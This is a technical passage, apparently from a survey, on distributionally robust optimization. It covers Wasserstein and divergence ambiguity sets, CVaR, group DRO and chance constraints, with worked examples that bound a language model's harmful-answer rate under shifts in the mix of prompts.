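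If the loss is a linear function $\theta^\top z$ and $d$ is Euclidean distance, $L$ is the length of the vector $\theta$, and DRO minimizes the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times that length. Penalizing the size of a model's weights is a standard way to reduce overfitting, called regularization. Kuhn and colleagues note that several popular penalties have this kind of robustness interpretation.

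In the newsvendor problem, each unit by which demand falls below the order loses one 5-dollar sale, so the loss has slope 5 there. With the normal demand of the earlier example, the best order is about 117 papers and the expected profit is about 372 dollars. In a ball of radius 2 around this distribution, the worst case lowers average sales by two papers and expected profit by 10 dollars. This reduction is the same for every sensible order, so the robust order is still 117. The planner does get a lower bound of about 362 dollars on expected profit for any distribution in the ball. More generally, a Wasserstein ball changes a decision only if some options are more sensitive than others to shifts in the distribution.

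An order-1 ball limits only the average distance that probability moves, so a tiny share of it can move very far. If the loss grows faster than the distance, the worst-case average loss may be infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a loss $z^2$ with all the data at zero. Moving a share $\varepsilon/r$ of the probability to the point $r$ uses exactly the radius $\varepsilon$ and gives an average loss of $\varepsilon r$, which grows without limit as $r$ increases. This problem can arise when the loss is damages in dollars, but not when it is a harm rate, which cannot exceed 100%.

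The Wasserstein distance of order 2 charges for squared distance and takes the square root of the cheapest average, which makes long moves expensive. In the example with $z^2$, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is then only $\varepsilon^2$. For a smooth loss and a small radius, the dual also gives a useful approximation. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss at $\hat z_i$, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase and whose length is the slope in that direction. Near $\hat z_i$, a move $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g_i^\top\delta$ and costs $\lambda\|\delta\|^2$. The best move is $\delta = g_i/2\lambda$, with a net gain of $\|g_i\|^2/4\lambda$. Adding the budget term $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ and choosing the best price gives

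$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(\hat P_n,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] \;\approx\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\hat z_i) + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|^2}.$$

Training against this ball is approximately ERM with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the approximation error is at most $M\varepsilon^2/2$, so it shrinks quickly as the radius shrinks but can outweigh the penalty when the radius is large. A gradient penalty is easy to add to neural network training, and it also appears in a Wasserstein version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

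Under order infinity, the highest order, no probability mass may move further than $\varepsilon$. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) uses it as a contrast to show a limitation of order 1. The orders differ most when the loss is steep in only a few places. The last column of the table assumes that the loss has a slope of 10 at 1% of the data points, zero at the rest, and at most 10 everywhere else.

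| Order | What the radius $\varepsilon$ limits | Rise in worst-case loss for small $\varepsilon$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance | At most $\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope | Up to $10\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | Root-mean-square distance | About $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square slope | $\varepsilon$ |
| Infinity | Largest distance | About $\varepsilon$ times the average slope | $0.1\varepsilon$ |

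Rare weaknesses are common in safety problems, and there a radius means little unless the developer also states the order.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, such as an image with a few changed pixels. Adversarial training defends against these inputs by searching around each training example for the nearby input with the highest loss and then training the model on that input. Its usual objective is

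$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{z:\,d(\hat z_i,z)\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,z).$$

This is DRO with a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, since each data point can move by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of how far the others move. With a ball of finite order, all the data points draw on one budget, so the worst-case distribution moves points furthest where doing so increases the loss most.

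In 2017, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned the dual into a training method. They fixed the price instead of the radius. With squared distance as the cost, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\|z-\hat z_i\|^2\big\}.$$

For each example, the algorithm starts at $\hat z_i$ and moves towards the point where the loss minus the penalty for moving is highest. It then updates the model's parameters to lower the loss at that point.

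A large penalty $\lambda$ on moving the input makes a guarantee possible. A neural network's loss can have many peaks as a function of its input, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. But if the loss's gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance and $\lambda$ exceeds $M/2$, the subtracted penalty curves downward more strongly than the loss can curve upward. The loss minus the penalty then has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. The guarantee requires a smooth network and doesn't cover large radii, because those correspond to small values of $\lambda$.

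Once the inner maxima are known, the dual inequality gives a certified upper bound on the worst-case loss. In an invented example, a model has an average loss of 0.20 on its data. With a penalty multiplier of 2, the penalized maxima average 0.26, and the maximizing points have an average squared distance of 0.02 from the data. The average loss is then at most $0.26 + 2\times0.02 = 0.30$ for every distribution within an order-2 distance of $\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.14$. This bound is exact, because the maximizing points form a distribution in the ball with an average loss of 0.30. The same calculation also bounds the loss over larger balls, but less tightly. At a squared radius of 0.05, for example, the bound is 0.36.

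A certificate of this kind applies to an average over a population whose inputs have shifted slightly, and does not guarantee that any particular input is safe. A claim about the population behind the data must also account for sampling error. The squared distance has a fairly clear meaning for small changes to an image's pixels, but no such obvious interpretation for prompts, which a language model's users can rewrite entirely.

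### Reaching outcomes that the data do not contain

Suppose hackers invent a fourth type of prompt after release. It has no share of the nominal mix, and the assistant gives a harmful answer to 60% of such prompts. An ambiguity set that only reweights observed prompts gives no weight to the new type, however large its radius. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05, with the new type at distance 1 from the others, up to 5% of traffic can shift to the new type, which raises the worst-case harm rate to about 3.1%.

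The same difference matters even without a deliberate attack. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider a quantity with a continuous distribution, such as a temperature. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the data gives positive probability to each exact value observed, which a continuous distribution never does, so the ball excludes the true distribution however much data the planner has. A Wasserstein ball contains both discrete and continuous distributions and can include the true one. However, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) point out in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the radius this requires shrinks very slowly as data accumulates when outcomes have many dimensions. Some divergences allow outcomes absent from the data, but Gao and Kleywegt observe that how much probability can move to these outcomes doesn't depend on how extreme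 they are.

To compute a bound that includes unseen outcomes, the developer needs to know the loss there. That loss is known for three types with known harm rates, but nobody has graded prompts that have yet to be written. A cautious developer could assume that some prompt draws a harmful answer every time. If every such prompt is at distance 1 from ordinary traffic, the radius of 0.05 still limits the harm rate to about 5.1%. If one is at distance 0.1, the radius allows half of all traffic to shift to it, and the bound rises to about 50%. The Wasserstein bound is therefore informative for text only if harmful prompts are far from harmless ones under a distance that someone can justify.

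### Why deep networks get approximations

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned the worst-case calculation into a finite convex program, which standard software can solve reliably. Their result requires the set of outcomes to be convex and the loss to be a maximum of finitely many concave functions of the outcome, a condition much like Delage's for moment sets. A deep network's loss generally does not have this form, and the set of possible texts isn't convex, so the inner search is not guaranteed to find the maximum. Training adds a second obstacle, because the loss isn't convex in the network's weights.

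The software library presented in *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reflects this divide. It offers 79 combinations of ambiguity sets and models, with exact optimization for linear and kernel models but only approximate methods for neural networks and decision-tree ensembles. Exact solutions can also be slow. On 10,000 samples, one Wasserstein variant designed to resist outliers took almost three hours in its original form and about two and a half minutes after the developers reorganized and approximated parts of the calculation.

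Approximations in a stress test can overstate or understate the risk. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that their convex program still gives an upper bound when the loss violates their conditions, though that bound may be far too high. Overestimating a Lipschitz constant also overstates the risk. Gradient ascent can understate it, because any point it finds gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. In the example with 1,000 logged prompts, suppose the search misses the close failures and returns a distance of 2 from every harmless prompt to the nearest harmful one. The calculated worst-case harm rate would be 1.1% instead of the correct 2.6%.

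## Ambiguity sets that reweight the observed data

A Wasserstein ball requires a distance between outcomes, and a sensible distance between prompts is hard to find. Most DRO methods for language models avoid this problem by changing only the weight of each observed example. They need only the loss on each example, which training already computes.

### Divergence balls

Let the weight $r(z)$ be the ratio of an outcome's probability under $Q$ to its probability under the nominal distribution $P$. A weight of 3 means that the outcome is three times as common under $Q$. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of these weights, with $f(1)=0$:

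$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[f(r(z))\big].$$

It is zero when every weight is 1 and grows as the weights become more uneven. Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, protect a model against every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most a radius $\rho$. For $n$ observed examples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the worst-case expected loss is

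$$\max_{r\ge 0}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i)\le\rho,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=1.$$

In the Kullback–Leibler case, the worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss:

$$r_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\gamma}}{\frac1n\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/\gamma}}.$$

The number $\gamma>0$ sets how sharply the weights favour high losses, and a binary search finds the value at which the divergence equals $\rho$. To see why these weights are the worst ones, let $Q^*$ be the distribution they produce. The divergence of any $Q$ from $Q^*$ cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

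$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \gamma\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\gamma}\big],$$

with equality only when $Q=Q^*$. No other distribution in the ball can therefore have a higher average loss. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) includes this identity, known as the Gibbs variational principle, among its tools, and the same exponential weights appear in a Kullback–Leibler version of DPO.

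If $\gamma$ is 2.5 percentage points for the original assistant, the exponentials are 1.004 for routine prompts, 1.041 for ambiguous ones and 7.389 for hostile ones, and their average over the nominal mix is 1.071. Multiplying each nominal share by its exponential and dividing by that average gives a worst mix of 84.4% routine, 8.7% ambiguous and 6.9% hostile prompts, with a harm rate of 0.36%. The radius is about 0.076, just large enough to include the worst mix the developer permitted earlier (77%, 20% and 3%), which has a harm rate of 0.178%. The divergence ball gives a higher harm rate because it has no separate limit on hostile prompts.

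The chi-squared case leads to a simpler formula. Write each weight as $1+\delta_i$, so that the $\delta_i$ average zero and their squares average at most $\rho$. The rise in the average loss is the average of $\delta_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the ordinary average loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, so

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)},$$

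provided that the weights that attain it are all non-negative. DRO with a small ball is thus roughly ERM with a penalty on uneven performance. Small Kullback–Leibler balls behave in the same way, with $2\rho$ in place of $\rho$. In the assistant example, the harm rates of the three types have a standard deviation of about 0.50 percentage points, and the approximation gives 0.26% at a radius of 0.076. The exact figure is 0.36%, so a developer who used the variance formula for a stress test at that radius would understate the risk.

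The choice of $f$ also affects how much data the method needs. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences for which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. A lower $k$ allows more extreme weights and protects against larger shifts, but the worst case then depends on rarer examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$ and like $n^{-1/3}$ for $k=1.5$, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data in the first case and eight times as much in the second.

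### Capping the weight of each example

A limit on the largest weight is easier to interpret than a divergence. It leads to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Its usual formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest.

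If no example may have a weight above $1/\alpha$, the worst case gives that maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the total probability reaches 1. These examples make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the nominal probability, so the worst-case expected loss is their average loss, which is CVaR. Any other permitted weighting shifts some probability from them to examples with lower or equal losses. Duchi and Namkoong point out that this ambiguity set covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, so the planner need not know in advance which one will matter.

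With a factor of 20, $\alpha$ is 5%. The assistant's hostile prompts can rise from 1% to 20% of traffic. Ambiguous prompts, with a nominal share of 9%, can absorb the remaining 80%, so no routine prompts remain. The harm rate is

$$0.20\times5\% + 0.80\times0.1\% = 1.08\%,$$

compared with 0.068% on the nominal mix. The formula agrees: with $\eta=0.1\%$, it gives $0.1\% + 20\times0.01\times4.9\% = 1.08\%$. The retrained version has a worst-case harm rate of 0.56%.

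A developer who uses CVaR should check which cases the worst fraction is drawn from. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning from human feedback that averages the reward over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. This guards against occasional bad responses but not against a change in the mix of prompts, because the average over prompts still uses the nominal mix.

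### Inputs with no weight

As the example of a fourth type of prompt showed, reweighting cannot give weight to an input that has none in the data, because any multiple of zero is zero. This holds for CVaR and for every f-divergence ball as Duchi and Namkoong define it. In mathematical terms, $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

When the nominal distribution is a log of prompts, reweighting cannot add prompts that are missing from the log, so the worst-case loss cannot exceed the highest loss in the log, whatever the radius. If none of the logged prompts drew a harmful answer, the worst-case harm rate is 0%, even if the developer allows weights of a million. That figure can easily mislead, because a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the traffic has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000 prompts.

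If the ambiguity set reweights types of prompts instead of single prompts, the bound also covers unseen prompts of the known types, as long as the distribution within each type stays the same.

### Reweighting known groups

Groups also keep the worst case from being made up of unrelated examples that would never occur together. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, where they trained small language models on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news and tested them only on reviews. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. With ERM, a model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. Applying CVaR to single sentences raised perplexities above 80, because the worst fraction could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

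Their method, topic CVaR, caps the weight of topics instead. A clustering algorithm sorted the sentences into 10 topics, and training used the sorting rule above to upweight the topics with the highest average loss. The researchers also subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent unpredictability from its loss. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews however good the model is. Compared with ERM, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on reviews and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which resemble the training data but are not part of it. The guarantee does not cover the TripAdvisor result, so that result is evidence only about this pair of datasets.

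Group DRO drops the cap and minimizes the loss of the worst group. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its current loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tested it on three classification tasks in which a superficial feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the feature is the background behind the bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the feature is the person's gender. In MultiNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the feature is the presence of negation words such as "never". Each combination of label and feature formed a group.

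| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made little or no difference on the other two datasets. The networks were over-parameterized, with enough parameters to fit the training data almost perfectly. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, group DRO has no clear worst group to upweight, even if the model does badly on new examples from one of them. Strong regularization, such as stopping training early, prevents this fit and forces a trade-off between groups. ERM then does badly on the small groups, while group DRO does better on them but lowers average accuracy by about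 1 to 3 points. If a language model has learned to refuse every harmful prompt in its training set, group DRO has no failures left to upweight, much as with the unregularized networks.

The protection extends only to mixtures of the chosen groups. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Jeong, Kahng and Kim, enlarges the set by training a separate classifier head for each group and evaluating every head on every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.9 points. The added pairings of heads and groups still use data from the original groups, so they introduce no new kinds of input.

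### The outlier objection

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that reweighting single examples can produce the same classifier as ERM, and so add no robustness. When the loss is 1 for every error and 0 otherwise, the worst case raises the weight of all errors equally. A classifier with fewer errors on the nominal distribution therefore also has fewer in the worst case, unless the worst-case error rate has already reached 100%.

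Which version of the assistant looks better depends on whether the weights apply to single answers or to types of prompt. If single answers can have weights of up to 20, the worst-case harm rate is 20 times the nominal one, or 1.36% for the original version and 1.66% for the retrained one. The original looks better, as it does on the nominal mix. If the same cap applies to types of prompt, the retrained version looks better, with a worst-case rate of 0.56% against 1.08% for the original.

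Classifiers usually train on a smooth substitute for the error count, but Hu and colleagues found similar problems with these substitutes. They showed that a solution of the robust problem for a given loss is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily and is therefore more sensitive to outliers. These conclusions apply to classification. When the same graded loss is used in training and testing, the steeper loss may bring real robustness, though it remains sensitive to outliers.

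They proposed reweighting groups instead. On Adult, a census dataset, they compared error rates under the worst mix of classes in a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. ERM and DRO on single examples both had an error rate of 30.4%. DRO on classes reduced this to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the outlier problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of the 5,049 training examples, DRO became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which badly hurt DRO's performance but barely affected ERM's.

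DORO discards a small fraction of the highest-loss examples in each batch before applying CVaR or a chi-squared ball to the rest. On CelebA, with different groups from those of Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Training uses no group labels, but model selection in these experiments did, and none of the alternatives tested was satisfactory.

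Trimming is risky when the rare failures are real. If the assistant's developer discards the 1% of prompts with the highest harm rate, this removes all the hostile prompts, and the worst-case harm rate at a factor of 20 falls from 1.08% to 0.1%. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) goes further by using the distribution in the divergence ball with the lowest loss, which gives suspicious examples less weight. Someone has to check whether the high-loss examples are errors or genuine failures to decide which treatment is right, because the losses alone are not enough to tell.

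In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) treat corrupted training data and later distribution shift as separate problems. They argue that f-divergence sets can be counterproductive here because these sets amplify outliers, so they use a Wasserstein ball of order 1 instead. If an attacker has replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, their algorithm estimates the robust objective with an error that grows like $\sqrt\epsilon$. The guarantee covers generalized linear models with convex losses, so it does not extend to deep networks.

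### Noise in the weights

Recent work on neural networks has focused on keeping the weights on the data stable. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, warn against computing the exact worst-case weights at every step, because a high loss early in training may only mean that the model has not yet learned the example. Their optimizer changes group weights gradually and penalizes their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) gives an example of what the penalty prevents, a training step at which a model without it had all the weight on the hardest group. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) applies a similar penalty to continued pretraining of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, but presents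 the experiment as preliminary.

In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that plain group DRO often responds to noise. They trained a small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions, and used group DRO to weight the three domains. The domain with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. Leaving aside sudden spikes, the gap between the worst domain and the next was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of steps. A brief spike in the code loss raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed until the end of training.

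Their revised method clips unusual losses, responds less to differences that are within the noise, and compares each domain with its own best earlier result. It beat plain group DRO on five of six benchmarks. The noise adjustment seems to have contributed more than the worst-case reweighting. In single runs, removing the noise adjustment lowered all six scores, by up to 4.7%, while removing the reweighting lowered five by at most 2% and raised the sixth by 1.3%.

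Groups can be defined by a model's performance instead of by labels. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them, and re-sort them as it improves. To limit the effect of noise, they move a problem to another group only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a margin. On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, upweighting the difficult groups raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9% to 13%, relative to a standard reinforcement learning method. This helps direct training, but it doesn't provide a safety bound for any fixed group of users. The success rate defines the groups, so the hardest group has a low success rate as long as it contains any problems.

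## Chance constraints and their use in language model fine-tuning

Many safety requirements permit a small share of failures, as when a flood barrier may fail in one year out of a thousand. A limit on the probability of failure is called a chance constraint. Charnes and Cooper set out the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). The method grew out of their work with Symonds on how to make, store and distribute heating oil at Standard Oil of New Jersey. A refiner that cannot stock enough oil for every conceivable winter can aim to have enough for 99% of them.

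In the notation of the earlier constrained problem, the planner solves

$$\min_\theta \; h(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{z\sim P}\big[g(\theta,z) > 0\big] \le \alpha,$$

where $h$ is the cost to keep low, $g$ is positive when the requirement fails, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated probability of failure. If $g$ only records whether an answer is harmful, this probability is the harm rate, and checking a given model is the stress test described earlier. Chance constraints raise new questions when $g$ is a graded quantity, such as a harm score, or when the developer has to search for a model that meets the constraint.

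### Why the search is hard

Chance constraints are often not convex, which means that a blend of two acceptable decisions may be unacceptable. Suppose a company must clear all reports of harmful content on at least 90% of days. Its current staff can do this on 80% of days. On another 10% it needs ten more Spanish speakers, and on the remaining 10% it needs ten more Korean speakers. Hiring either group of ten meets the requirement, but hiring five of each doesn't, because the company then still clears its reports on only 80% of days. The planner has to choose which scenarios to leave uncovered, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly with the number of scenarios. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard even when every requirement is linear, so there is probably no efficient method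 that solves all cases.

Chance constraints are also hard to use when training neural networks. The number of failures on a dataset changes only when an example crosses the threshold, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't affect it. Its gradient is then zero, and gradient descent can't use it to reduce failures.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, replace the count with a ramp. For any $t>0$, the quantity $\max(1+g/t,\,0)$ is never negative, and it is above 1 whenever the requirement fails. Its average is therefore at least the probability of failure, and it is enough to require

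$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(1+g/t,\,0)\big] \le \alpha.$$

Multiplying by $t/\alpha$ and rearranging gives

$$-t + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(g+t,\,0)\big] \le 0.$$

The left-hand side is the earlier formula for CVaR with $\eta=-t$. With the best choice of $t$, the condition becomes $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(g)\le0$, so $g$ must average at most zero over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. This condition is convex in $\theta$ if $g$ is. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other convex function used in place of the ramp gives a tighter approximation.

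The CVaR condition is stricter than the chance constraint. Suppose at most 1% of answers may have a harm score above 4. In a sample of 1,000 answers, five score 5, the next five score 3.5 and the rest score less. Only 0.5% of the answers score above 4, so the sample meets the chance constraint. But the worst ten average 4.25, so it fails the CVaR condition. It would pass if the five answers that scored 3.5 had scored 2.5.

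This strictness can be useful for safety because a chance constraint ignores how bad each failure is, treating a score of 4.1 and a score of 400 alike. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner pays for correcting each failure, and concludes that the chance-constrained approach is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

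Convex approximations can also be too conservative. Nemirovski and Shapiro chose a portfolio of 65 assets to maximize the profit it would reach with 95% probability. They replaced the ramp with an exponential function because the exponential is easier to compute. The resulting portfolio had a target profit of 5.9% and missed it in only 0.2% of simulations, although the constraint allowed 5%. Robust optimization would have been even more conservative, keeping all the money in cash for a profit of zero. Nemirovski and Shapiro then loosened the tolerance until the simulated failure rate was close to 5%, which raised the target to 6.9%. But this tuning relies on simulations from a known distribution, and it removes a margin that might have helped if the distribution had shifted.

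Ignoring uncertainty is usually worse than using a convex approximation of the chance constraint. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* give a small example in which a constraint must hold with 90% probability. Two convex approximations satisfied the constraint in 96% of new samples, compared with 3% for a plan based on average values.

### Chance constraints over an ambiguity set

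The distributionally robust version requires the limit to hold under every distribution in the ambiguity set:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\Pr_{z\sim Q}\big[g(\theta,z)>0\big] \le \alpha.$$

Kuhn and colleagues credit El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003) and Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006) with early work on this problem for distributions with known moments. If only the mean and variance of a score are known, it follows from Cantelli's inequality that the limit has to be at least

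$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

standard deviations above the mean.

| Tolerated failure probability | Margin for a normal distribution | Margin when only the mean and variance are known |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 standard deviations | 3 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1,000 |

In the earlier example, harm scores had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. To guarantee that at most 1% of scores reach 4, the developer would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.30 without raising the mean. If the scores were known to be normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.29 would be low enough. The first limit is stricter because the developer doesn't know the shape of the tails. *Chance constrained optimization*, a set of slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, calls a 99.9% requirement "meaningless" unless the planner is sure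 about the tails.

In exchange, the problem becomes easier to solve. For a linear score $\theta^\top z$ with a limit $b$, the robust constraint is

$$\theta^\top\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\,\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta} \;\le\; b,$$

which is convex in $\theta$. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann also cite a result by Zymler and colleagues that the worst-case CVaR condition is exact for this ambiguity set if the planner chooses its scaling factors optimally. Here the CVaR condition adds no further caution, because the moment set already contains distributions for which it is exact.

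Hu and Hong showed that, for a Kullback–Leibler ball, the robust constraint is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the nominal distribution with a smaller tolerance. If the ball reweights single answers and has a radius of 0.01, keeping the worst-case failure rate at 1% requires a nominal rate of about 0.16%. At the radius of 0.076 from the earlier example, the nominal rate must be about 2 in a million.

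For a Wasserstein ball, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann derive a condition on distances. Let $d_1\le d_2\le\dots\le d_n$ be the distances from the data points to the nearest unsafe outcome, in increasing order. The constraint holds over a ball of radius $\varepsilon>0$ exactly when

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} d_i \;\ge\; \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the smallest average distance the data must move for a fraction $\alpha$ of it to become unsafe. Dividing both sides by $\alpha$ shows that the fraction $\alpha$ of the data closest to the unsafe set must be at an average distance of at least $\varepsilon/\alpha$ from it.

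In the log of 1,000 prompts from the Wasserstein section, one prompt draws a harmful answer, 20 are at distance 0.5 from the nearest harmful prompt, and the rest are at distance 2. With a tolerance of 1%, the constraint depends on the average distance of the ten nearest prompts, which is 0.45. A radius of 0.02 requires an average of 2, so the constraint fails, and it holds only up to a radius of 0.0045. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, a radius of 0.02 would require a distance of 200, but no prompt in the log is further than 2 from a harmful one. Very small tolerances therefore cannot be met unless the radius is tiny or harmful prompts are very far away.

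For linear safety conditions, the distances have simple formulas, so Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann can solve the problem exactly with a mixed-integer program that has one yes-or-no variable for each data point. They also show that the CVaR approximation can give much worse solutions than the exact method. Language models have no such formula, so the developer has to search for the nearest prompt that draws a harmful answer.

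In *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) tested this kind of constraint under shift by training simple rules for switching power generators on and off and for assigning staff to shifts. Their robust rules were more conservative when the test data came from the training distribution. Under shift, they reduced unmet demand and lowered total cost by up to 76.5% compared with rules trained to imitate optimal past decisions. Unlike the imitation rules, the robust rules also took costs and feasibility into account during training, which may explain some of the gain.

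### Scenarios and test counts

The scenario approach replaces the probability with a random sample. The planner draws $N$ outcomes, called scenarios, and finds the best decision that meets the requirement in all of them. It isn't necessary to know the distribution, only to be able to sample from it. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a result by Calafiore and Campi for requirements that are convex in the decision. Under mild additional conditions, the solution satisfies the chance constraint with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

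$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2n}{\alpha}\ln\frac{12}{\alpha} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + 2n,$$

where $n$ is now the number of decision variables. With 200 variables, a tolerance of 1% and 99% confidence, this comes to 285,063 scenarios.

The number of variables matters because the planner fits the decision to the sample. For a model with a billion weights, the same formula gives about 1.4 trillion scenarios. Even with that many, the theorem wouldn't apply, because the requirements placed on a neural network are not convex in its weights.

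Testing a finished model takes far fewer samples. If the true failure rate is above $\alpha$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ independent tests is less than $(1-\alpha)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}.$$

A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% needs 299 tests without a failure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If some tests fail, Nemirovski and Shapiro's binomial bound gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, this rate is 0.30% with no failures, 0.47% with one and 1.05% with five.

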